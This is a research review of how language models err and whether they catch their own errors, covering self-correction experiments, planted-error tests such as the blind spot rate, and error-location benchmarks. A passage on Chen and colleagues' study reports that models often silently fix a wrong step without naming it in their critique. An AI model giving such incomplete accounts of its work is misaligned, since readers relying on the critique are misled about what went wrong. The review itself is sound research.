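No published work appears to classify language models' own errors by Reason's four kinds. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024) applies the four kinds to people who use models, who may, for example, make more mistakes because a model's wrong output is hard to tell from correct output. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) take twelve well-known causes of human error and look for counterparts in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Their counterpart to fatigue is a task with more text than the agent can process,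 which makes it lose track of earlier instructions.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and stress that these categories don't assume human-like cognition. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent adds a payment system to a website. They count overlooking existing code as a failure of observation and leaving out the error-handling code as a failure of execution, although James Reason might call the omission a lapse.

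Applying Reason's kinds to models is therefore an inference, but other researchers have drawn similar lines under different names:

- A model makes a slip when it copies an income of 48,200 as 42,800. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of a model that sets up 3 × 7 correctly and computes 22. For agents, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category called "action mismatch", in which the agent's action contradicts its own reasoning.
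- A model makes a lapse when a user asks for a summary with dates and it leaves the dates out. *AgentRx* (2026) separates agents that pursue the right goal but skip required steps from agents that misunderstand what the user wants.
- A rule-based mistake can occur when someone alters a well-known puzzle. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the altered version says that the bat costs a dollar, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that still answers 5 is applying a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) describes agents that treat the defaults in reusable instructions as requirements of the task at hand.
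- A knowledge-based mistake occurs when a model gives a wrong year of birth because it never learned the right one, or learned a false one.

Rules that fit only part of the evidence are especially hard to catch. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for short programs that reproduced the wrong answers, and found them for about half of people's wrong answers. Of these, 21% matched a rule that explained some of the examples but not all. One such rule was to pick the rightmost object, when the correct rule was to pick the rarest. It worked for the first two examples and failed on the third, so testing it on only the first two would not have revealed the error. Models' errors showed the same tendency.

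Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, classified the errors of people and models in the same video games. The players had to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. People thought aloud as they played, while the models left written records and had software to help them with tasks such as memory and planning. The researchers then counted how many errors the players later corrected:

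| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Input differed from what the player intended | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Plan failed to reach its goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Wrong belief about a rule of the game | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |

For people, the order matches what the mismatch principle predicts, although 15 wrong beliefs is a very small sample. The models made only seven execution errors, too few to compare, but their wrong beliefs did survive more often than their failed plans. The game responded to every move, so these rates don't measure unaided self-correction. The sample also includes only players who won, which probably excludes players who never gave up a crucial wrong belief. The models had far more wrong beliefs than people did, perhaps partly because models write down explicit claims that a researcher can check.

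### Where the comparison with people strains

Researchers who study spreadsheet errors have long faced the problem of not knowing what the person who made the spreadsheet intended. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) points out that telling a rule-based mistake from a knowledge-based one normally requires hearing the person think aloud. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) adds that errors of planning and memory probably leave few traces in the spreadsheet.

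A language model's closest equivalent to an intention is a plan in its reasoning trace or a pattern in its activations. A trace resembles thinking aloud, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model gives only a short answer, there may be no separate plan to find.

One wrong answer can also fit several kinds of error. A model that writes 1843 instead of 1834 may have swapped two digits or learned the wrong year. LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs that reproduced the same wrong answer. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) distinguish observed failures from the labels researchers choose and from the underlying causes, which nobody observes directly. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), for instance, labels errors by the skill the model failed to show, which does not necessarily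 explain why it failed.

In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) argues that coding errors by people and by models may look alike but have fundamentally different causes, human cognition in one case and statistical prediction in the other. He also argues that a model cannot recognise its failures on its own because it lacks awareness. Gemma's results on the trivia questions count against this second claim, since it could partly tell its wrong answers from its right ones without any outside information. He could reply that Gemma did so only because researchers told it to check. Either way, he is right that a model's error need not have the same cause as a person's.

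Classifying a model's errors by where the evidence against them lies is safer than classifying them by intention, and it still leads to different expectations for each kind. The evidence against a slip is in text the model can read, such as the source of a miscopied number. For a lapse, the evidence is in the prompt, but nothing in the answer draws attention to it. For a rule-based mistake of the bat-and-ball type, it is a detail of the prompt that a familiar pattern can obscure. For a knowledge-based mistake, it is usually outside the text.

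### Four predictions

The predictions apply to a model that checks its own answer without outside information. Testing them requires comparing how often the model catches each kind of error at similar false alarm rates.

Models should catch most of their slips, such as a miscopied digit, because both the original and the copy are in the context and the model may not make the same mistake again. They are less likely to catch errors caused by a lasting weakness, such as difficulty multiplying long numbers, because they may fail in the same way when they recalculate. The prediction about slips would be wrong if models missed them as often as they missed false facts.

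Models should catch lapses, such as leaving out a required date, only if they check the requirements one by one. A general instruction to look for errors directs them to what the answer contains, so they would overlook what is missing. Going through a list should help a model considerably because, unlike a forgetful person, it usually still has the requirement in its prompt. If models found just as many omissions when asked only whether the answer was correct, that would count against this prediction.

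A model will probably approve its own rule-based mistakes with high confidence. When it rereads its answer, the altered puzzle still resembles the original bat-and-ball puzzle, which may make 5 cents look right again. If so, models should be about as confident in wrong answers to altered puzzles as in right answers to the originals. This is the least secure of the predictions, because the model still has the altered wording and might find the mistake on a careful second reading. The evidence from humans is also mixed. Alexander's pilots seldom caught their rule-based mistakes, but Rizzo's participants caught most of theirs.

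Models may suspect their knowledge-based mistakes but will probably often be unable to correct them. A model that never learned a fact has only weak evidence for any answer, so it may doubt its guess without having a better one. The gap between detection and correction should therefore be wider for these mistakes than for slips. If a model has firmly learned a falsehood, however, it would favour the same wrong answer both when answering and when checking, and would probably repeat it with confidence until an outside check exposed it.

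## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer

The most direct way to test these predictions is to let a model make errors and see whether it corrects them. Researchers ask it questions with known answers, have it review its responses, and compare its final answers with its first ones. The great strength of this design is that the errors are the model's own, but researchers seldom record what kind of error each one was.

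In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts. They asked the model a question, told it to review its answer and report any problems, then asked the question again with the review attached. Other researchers merge the last two steps. The prompts don't indicate whether the first answer was right, so the design measures intrinsic self-correction.

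### Gains and losses

A review can do harm as well as good, because the model may abandon a right answer. The accuracy of the final answers therefore depends on two kinds of change:

final accuracy = first accuracy + share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, published both shares for five models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, two of their tests came out like this:

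| | 234 logic formulas | 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 177 (75.6%) | 87 (21.75%) |
| Wrong, then right | 42 (17.9%) | 51 (12.75%) |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 53 (13.25%) |
| Wrong both times | 15 (6.4%) | 209 (52.25%) |
| Accuracy before and after | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |

On the logic formulas, revision corrected some wrong answers and made no right ones wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, it changed 104 of the 400 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but these changes nearly cancelled out, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

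Haiku corrected 74% of its wrong answers on the formulas but only 20% on the multiple-choice questions, where it also spoiled 38% of its right ones. It still came out nearly even because it had almost twice as many wrong answers to correct as right answers to spoil. A more accurate model would not have had that cushion. If a model's first accuracy is a, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and it spoils a share s of its right ones, revision helps only when

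c × (1 − a) > s × a

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and then changes 2% of those correct answers to wrong ones during review, it has to correct more than 18% of its wrong answers to raise its accuracy. At 99% initial accuracy, the same 2% rate would lower its accuracy even if it corrected every original error.

### Early gains and where they came from

The design became popular in 2023 through Self-Refine, a method by Aman Madaan and colleagues in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints their results. GPT-4's score for reversing the sentiment of a text rose from 3.8 to 36.2, but its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The big gains came on tasks where evaluators pick the text they prefer, so these gains are weak evidence that the model found errors.

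Other early methods reported large gains on questions with definite answers. As mentioned earlier, some of them used the answer key to stop revising as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds of review:

| | First answer | After one and two rounds, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1%, 74.7% | 84.3% |
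| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1%, 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5%, 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5%, 80.0% | 85.5% |

In every row, accuracy rose with the key and fell without it. A model can gain accuracy with the key even if it is not good at reviewing. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had ruled out each wrong choice and guessed again at random, up to twice, it would have corrected half of its errors and reached about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

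Some apparent gains also came from weak first prompts. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a text that included a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues repeated it with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the revision prompts explained the task better than the first prompt did. When they put full instructions in the first prompt, the model's first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

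The wording of the review prompt also mattered. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 62% of a sample of mathematics problems right at first. After one round of review, its score fell to 43.5%, 46.5% or 58%, depending on which of three neutral prompts it was given to check its answer. It seems likely that some of the prompts made the model more willing to reject any answer, right or wrong, which would change its criterion for rejecting answers but not its sensitivity to errors.

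Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that no major study had shown successful intrinsic self-correction by prompting alone on general tasks under fair conditions. For a fair test, they require the first answer to be the best the model can give with the information available to it, and they rule out any use of the answer key. They also recommend measuring error detection directly. Claims that self-correction beats other methods should be tested against alternatives that use as much computation, such as a majority vote among several independent answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a simple vote among nine answers reached 88.2%.

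Kamoi and colleagues allowed for exceptions. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, for instance, a model can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. They also expected self-correction to work where a model can easily verify its answer, and their example was the task Huang and colleagues tested, including a set of words. Huang and colleagues' result shows that easy verification isn't sufficient. With a good first prompt, the model had few omissions left to fix, and its revisions made the answers worse overall.

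### Tasks that allow a real check

Stav and colleagues set out to find the tasks on which self-correction does help. They chose four sets of questions and three word games. The logic formulas were larger versions of the puzzle in the previous section, with 19 variables and 40 clauses in one example. Every formula had a solution, so the model could always test its proposal clause by clause. The reasoning questions, some with short answers and some with multiple choice, came from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. The last set consisted of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. In percentage points, each model gained and lost:

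| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | +32.5 / −2.1 | +17.9 / 0 | +14.5 / −0.4 | +22.6 / −0.4 | +3.0 / 0 |
| Reasoning, short answer | +12.7 / −4.1 | +9.9 / −6.8 | +14.1 / −2.4 | +14.8 / −9.6 | +1.8 / −0.4 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | +8.5 / −9.75 | +12.75 / −13.25 | +7.0 / −3.25 | +15.5 / −9.75 | +4.0 / −2.9 |
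| Expert questions | +9.0 / −6.0 | +11.0 / −8.5 | +15.0 / −8.5 | +15.5 / −8.5 | +10.6 / −9.3 |

(Gemini Pro is version 3 in the first three rows and version 2.5 in the last, because Google withdrew the newer preview during the study.)

The gains are large in most rows, but the models lost unusually few right answers on the logic formulas. Mistral Large is the clearest example because it started at only 35% accuracy. It corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 81 right answers to wrong ones. If it had ignored its first answers and solved every formula again, with the 65% accuracy it reached after revision, it could have lost as many as 28 right answers. The true number would be lower, because a formula that was easy the first time would be easy again. Mistral evidently kept its right answers because it could identify them as right.

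Haiku's results on the expert questions look quite different. It got 22 of the 200 right at first and 27 after revision, but only five were right both times. Of its 178 wrong answers, 12% became right, and of its 22 right answers, 23% stayed right. If the second answer had been a fresh guess unrelated to the first, both figures would have been about 13.5%. With only 22 right answers, the difference between 12% and 23% could easily be chance. Haiku's accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but these results provide hardly any evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

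Multiple choice as such does not seem to cause this instability. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six older and mostly small models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. With multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. With open-ended questions, they corrected many errors in the first round or two, but after that they changed more and more right answers to wrong ones. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona told Communications of the ACM that the models he studied favoured their own output, and that this bias grew with every round of self-correction.

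Stav and colleagues also examined whether checkability explains why the gain from revision differed across the 23 reasoning tasks. They had two other language models rate each task from 1 to 100 for how easily someone could verify an answer without outside information, and separately for how much reasoning the task required. The rank correlation with the average gain from revision (1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated) was 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning.

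Revision raised scores by 7.9 points on sorting words, which the raters considered easy to verify, and lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films, which they considered very hard to verify. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic-grid puzzles, which had a checkability rating of only 36. Matching brackets had the highest rating, 83, but improved by just 3.1 points. The correlation between checkability and improvement was also weak for some models, at 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.26 for Mistral.

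Part of the correlation may come from the prompts. On the short-answer tasks, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues kept extra facts out of the later prompts, but permission to reason is itself an advantage. It should help most with counting, sorting and date arithmetic, which the raters also considered easy to verify. The expert questions are a fairer test because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Net gains on those questions ranged from 1 to 7 points and were statistically significant for two of the five models. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute on any of the tasks.

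The prompts matter less for the main result on the logic formulas. The revision prompt told models to check every clause but the first prompt did not, so a better first prompt might have prevented many of the errors. But that would not explain why the models kept nearly all of their right answers.

When no answer is clearly right, a model may revise its answer without good reason. In the word game Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should point a partner to three words on the board and away from three others. Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues when it reviewed them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38%, and its average rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

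### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Gemini Pro had the smallest net gain on three of Stav and colleagues' four question sets, partly because it had fewer errors to correct. Li proposes a further reason, the error depth hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors are in how they approach the problem rather than in the arithmetic, and are therefore harder for them to correct.

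Li gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a standard set of school mathematics questions. Each model then judged its wrong solutions, tried to correct them, tried again with a hint about where the error was, and finally went through up to three rounds of checking and solving again. The models also classified their own errors:

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
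| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected over several rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |
| Calculation errors | 22% | 62% | 37% |
| Logic errors | 33% | 13% | 25% |
| Errors in setting up the problem | 44% | 25% | 38% |

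The strongest model, DeepSeek, reported the fewest calculation errors. It also corrected the smallest share of its errors, a finding Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) already cites this finding as an established result in a review of earlier work, without mentioning how few errors it is based on.

DeepSeek made only 30 errors. The two weaker models together corrected 28% of theirs, and a model with the same underlying rate would correct five or fewer out of 30 about 12% of the time by chance. The difference in the single-round test is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek is worse at correcting its errors.

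The difference over several rounds, 20% against more than 60%, is far too large to be due to chance. But Li's score for this test is the highest correction rate a model reached in any round, and picking the best round requires the answer key. All the solutions in the test were also wrong to begin with, so the models could not change a right answer to a wrong one. A weaker model fails many problems that it could solve on another try, and three rounds give it several tries. A model with 94% accuracy fails only a few problems, and it is more likely to fail those every time. Some of those problems may also have a wrong answer in the key, which checking would not fix. Neither explanation requires the stronger model to make a different kind of error.

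The evidence on error types is weaker still. The models labelled the errors themselves, and one of them, Claude, had failed to recognise 90% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's percentages cannot be based on all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. They would fit counts of four, three and two out of nine errors.

Even if the labels are accurate, they don't explain the correction rates well. Claude reported far fewer calculation errors than GPT-3.5 but corrected a slightly larger share of its errors. Li did not report how often the models corrected each type of error, which would have been the obvious way to test whether the type affects correction.

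The models also supplied the hints, each naming the step where it thought its solution went wrong. Li does not report how often the models named the right step. Li writes that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected three more errors with them than without. The other two plausibly did worse because wrong hints directed them to the wrong step.

Studies in which people labelled the errors have mixed results. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), three engineering experts classified 137 wrong answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026. Calculation errors were the largest category for all four models and the majority for the three stronger ones. The weakest model, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, made the most conceptual errors, such as using a wrong formula, which is the opposite of what Li's hypothesis implies.

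Other results from the same study support this. Gull and colleagues checked which intermediate results of the correct solution appeared in each wrong answer. At least one was missing in 63% to 78% of the wrong answers from most of the weaker models, but in only 20% of those from Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5's wrong answers usually included every intermediate result but gave a wrong final result.

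*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for Li. In the study, graduates in various subjects labeled the errors in long reasoning traces. Calculation errors made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 17.9% of the errors of QwQ-32B, a much smaller model.

Problem difficulty could reconcile these results. Gull and colleagues' experts found fewer conceptual errors on easy problems than on harder ones. A strong model gets most easy problems right, so a larger share of its errors comes from hard ones, where conceptual errors are more common for any model. Researchers would have to compare the errors of strong and weak models on the same problems to separate the effects of model strength and problem difficulty.

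### Detection by type of error

A study by He and colleagues also tested how well models find errors. They collected 1,236 reasoning traces from three models, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Human annotators marked the faulty sections, and other models had to find them. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

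Most of the models were best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting errors of strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 score of 36% for calculation errors and 23% for strategy errors. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are justified. We would expect this order from Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. But the models mostly reviewed traces written by other models, so the result reflects how hard each type of error is to detect in another model's work rather than in one's own.

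DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking all did worse when reviewing their own traces than when reviewing one another's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own. He et al. did not break these results down by type of error, so it is unclear whether the models missed more of their own slips, more of their own mistakes or both.

A reviewer can also notice a wrong plan late. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* compared where models located the first error in students' solutions with where it actually was. When the student had misunderstood the question, models tended to point to a much later step, but calculation and unit-conversion errors showed no such delay. Steps that follow from a misreading can look sound until one produces an odd result. This resembles the human results, in which people usually noticed knowledge-based mistakes only when an odd result appeared.

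### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answered directly or after a short explanation. Many newer models write a long reasoning trace first and often check their work along the way, so a separate review can catch only the errors those checks missed.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that repeated revision consistently improves the answers of models such as DeepSeek-R1, though with diminishing returns. Some of the methods it covers use web searches, so the result is not only about intrinsic self-correction. Gemini Pro's results in Stav and colleagues' study are more direct evidence. On the logic formulas, it corrected all seven of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On the expert questions, it corrected 17 answers but changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Gemini Pro thus showed the same contrast between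 the two tasks as the weaker models, but with fewer errors.

Reasoning seems to make models better at reviewing other people's work. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models looked for errors in English-language financial documents. Turning on reasoning mode in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B raised its F1 score from 24% to 45%. Most models still found fewer than half of the errors.

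It is less clear that reasoning helps models correct the errors they find. If detection is the main obstacle, as Kamoi and colleagues argue, models should be able to improve an answer once they have reliable feedback. But in *CCTU* (2026), where models used software tools under complex constraints, many failed to correct their errors even after receiving detailed feedback on them. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, and every other model corrected less than 60%, including OpenAI's o3 at 19%. Thinking mode raised the correction rates of some models and lowered those of others, possibly because longer reasoning led these models to defend a wrong approach.

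None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and the detection rates from 2023 to 2025 probably understate how well those models detect their own errors. The rule about gains and losses is even stricter for them, because a model that is nearly always right has few errors to correct, so even a few false alarms can cancel the gains.

### How the predictions hold up

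The results on logic formulas fit the idea behind the prediction about slips, that models should catch an error when the text contains the evidence against it. On average, revision reduced the number of wrong answers by about two thirds and made very few right answers wrong. However, nobody classified these errors. A wrong proposal may come from a slip or from a poor search method, and checking each clause exposes it either way. The results therefore support sorting errors by where the evidence lies more than they support a claim about slips in particular.

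The human-labelled data suggest that models find slips more easily than mistakes, but not that they catch most slips. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 36% on calculation errors, though it was reviewing long traces by other models, and a newer reviewer would probably score higher. Some calculation errors also reflect a lasting weakness in arithmetic rather than a slip.

The prediction for knowledge-based mistakes was that models often suspect an error but cannot correct it. Haiku's results on the expert questions are consistent with this, since it changed most of its right answers and found few new right ones. But expert questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, and a changed answer doesn't prove that the model suspected an error.

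Li's results make the prediction harder to test. GPT-3.5 recognised three times as many of its wrong solutions to school mathematics problems as it corrected, although these problems require almost no specialist knowledge. A wide gap between detection and correction is therefore not a reliable sign of a knowledge-based mistake. Testing the prediction requires detection, correction and false alarm rates for each kind of error, and none of these experiments provides all three for a model's own errors. Researchers can control the kind of error by inserting errors themselves, but the model is then reviewing errors it didn't make.

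## Experiments with planted errors, and training on them

Researchers plant an error by changing one step of a correct solution, so they know where the error is, what kind it is and what the correct step was. With natural errors, experts have to work this out afterwards, which is slow and expensive.

Researchers can also choose who appears to have made a planted error. A chat program passes the whole conversation to the model as one text, with markers that separate the user's part from the model's. If a researcher writes a wrong answer into the model's part, the model continues from it as it would from its own words. If the researcher puts the same answer in the user's part, it looks like someone else's. A model that corrects the error in the user's part but not in its own evidently has the knowledge to correct it, so something other than missing knowledge must cause the failure.

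### The blind spot rate

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) made this comparison with 14 open models that answer without first writing a long reasoning trace. The test has three levels of complexity. The lowest has 286 one-step questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter after A. For the middle level, a language model put one mistake into each of 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. The mistake was in understanding the problem, planning the solution or carrying it out. The highest level has 448 errors in solutions to much harder problems, and these errors are the most realistic.

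One of the simplest items asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, corrected 79.7% of the errors at this level when they were in the user's part, but only 13.6% when they were in its own. Tsui expresses the difference as a blind spot rate:

blind spot rate = 1 − (share corrected as the model's own ÷ share corrected as the user's)

For Llama that is 1 − 13.6/79.7, or 83%. A rate of 0 means that it makes no difference whose error it seems to be, and a negative rate means that the model corrects more errors in its own part. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%. They corrected the following shares of the planted errors:

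| | One-step questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's part | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own part | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In its own part, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B corrected one of the 286 simplest errors attributed to it, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of them. Better-known commercial models had the blind spot too. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected nearly every one-step error attributed to a user but only 43% of those attributed to itself.

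Every item contains an error, so the test can't measure a model's false alarm rate. This matters most at the lowest level, where half of the questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that contradicted everything it read would get all of those right.

### Why "Wait" helps

For the last row of the table, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue. The blind spot rate fell by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the mathematics problems.

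Part of the explanation may simply be that a model often ends its turn once an answer looks finished, and "Wait" makes it write more. In the texts that models learn from, the word also often introduces a second thought. Tsui likewise suspects that the effect comes from associations learned early in training.

However, "Wait" is also a hint, because in this test it only followed wrong answers. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested a similar hint on both right and wrong steps. Four small open models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At their first real error, they were 95% to 99.9% confident on average. Their confidence hardly separated wrong steps from right ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

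Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10% and had the models continue. They recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when it was 95%. But the same low figure after a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning and lowered their accuracy by up to 22.8 points. Lowering the stated confidence at every step could therefore do as much harm as good. It helps reliably only if the system already has a way to locate the errors.

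### Correcting an error without mentioning it

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted wrong claims such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning, then asked the model to check its work and name any wrong intermediate result. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a block labelled "memory". They tested 12 combinations of model and task with 30 problems each.

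In ten of the combinations, at least one of these labels significantly increased the share of errors that the model explicitly rejected, and the best label added 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.3 70B never named the planted error in its own reasoning about ordering puzzles, but it did so 93% of the time when the claim also came from a user.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, which could explain the effect even if the label had no effect of its own. To check this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim within the model's own reasoning. In the one combination where they report the comparison, the repetition added 7 points, and presenting the claim as memory added another 47. General warnings did little, and telling the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate from 17% to 3%.

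The final answers hardly changed, though, because the models had often recalculated and reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Some of what looks like a failure to notice errors is therefore a failure to report them. That omission matters a great deal to someone who reads the critique to find out what went wrong, even when the final answer is right.

Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had let the planted error stand when nobody asked for an audit, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not improve because it named the error every time under every label.

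The models' activations also suggest that the label matters. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of activations that distinguishes the user's part of a conversation from the model's. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 2% of planted errors in school mathematics, and 26% when its activations were shifted towards the user's side. A random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

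### Errors the model would not have made

A model doesn't need training to recognize an error like 1 + 1 = 3. Planted errors usually appear where the model would have got the answer right, so they contradict what it knows. When the model makes an error itself, whatever misled it may still mislead it when it checks.

Tsui examined this with errors that three small models had made themselves and failed to catch. When the same errors were presented as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 90% of planted errors in school mathematics and 58% of those in harder mathematics when they appeared in the user's part of the conversation. It corrected only 6% of its own errors from ProcessBench, a collection of models' mathematics solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Problem difficulty explains some of the gap, but even without the two hardest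 sets of problems the figure was only about 13%.

The natural errors are a selected group, because they exclude any that the models caught while writing. Still, moving an error to the user's part can help a model only if it has the knowledge to correct the error, and for most of these errors the models apparently did not. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a product of the experimental design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The result for natural errors implies that the models had the knowledge to correct at least 4% to 11% of them.

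This limits what researchers can learn from planted errors about the different kinds of error. A researcher can plant a faulty plan as easily as a miscopied digit, but if a model rejects the plan, that only shows that it doesn't share the misunderstanding behind it. Knowledge-based mistakes are hard to catch because the author believes them, which also makes them the hardest to imitate.

### Finding the wrong step

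Chen and colleagues planted the error themselves, so they knew where it was. In ordinary use, a person or a program has to find the error first. The best model that Tyen and colleagues tested in 2023 located the first mistake in only about half of the traces. They also tested whether a model could correct an answer when given the error's location, using errors that Google's PaLM 2 had made itself.

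Their program deleted the wrong step, had PaLM 2 rewrite it up to eight times until the result was different, and let the model finish from there. PaLM 2 then corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when the program restarted from a random step. Knowing the error's location helped, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also didn't need to understand its error, since it only had to produce a different step.

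Tyen and colleagues also simulated less reliable error locators. On most tasks, a locator had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled. No model they tested located errors that accurately overall.

Some newer models detect errors well, at least on easier material. *OPV* (2025) reports that most reasoning models notice when a ProcessBench solution contains an error, with F1 scores above 90%, but most open ones still struggle to locate it. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 a sample of 200 ProcessBench solutions with correct reference solutions. Claude located 85 of 100 first errors exactly and another nine to within one step, and it wrongly flagged only three of the 100 correct solutions. A year earlier, the models tested in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* had struggled even with reference solutions. Because a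 reference solution is outside information, Claude's result doesn't show how well it would find errors in its own work.

Models score much lower on harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. The researchers used the models' own errors because they thought that planted ones might not resemble them. They then tested 29 models on finding the first error in a solution. The score was the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawless solutions a model accepted and the percentage of flawed ones in which it picked the right step. GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 52.5 and Claude 39.3. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench.

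The weaker models failed in the same way, by approving almost everything. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on each step and took the first rejected one, GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini's to 62.8, but several weaker models' scores fell. On the separate task of judging every step, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) found no improvement from GPT-5, which scored 85.8, to its successor GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3.

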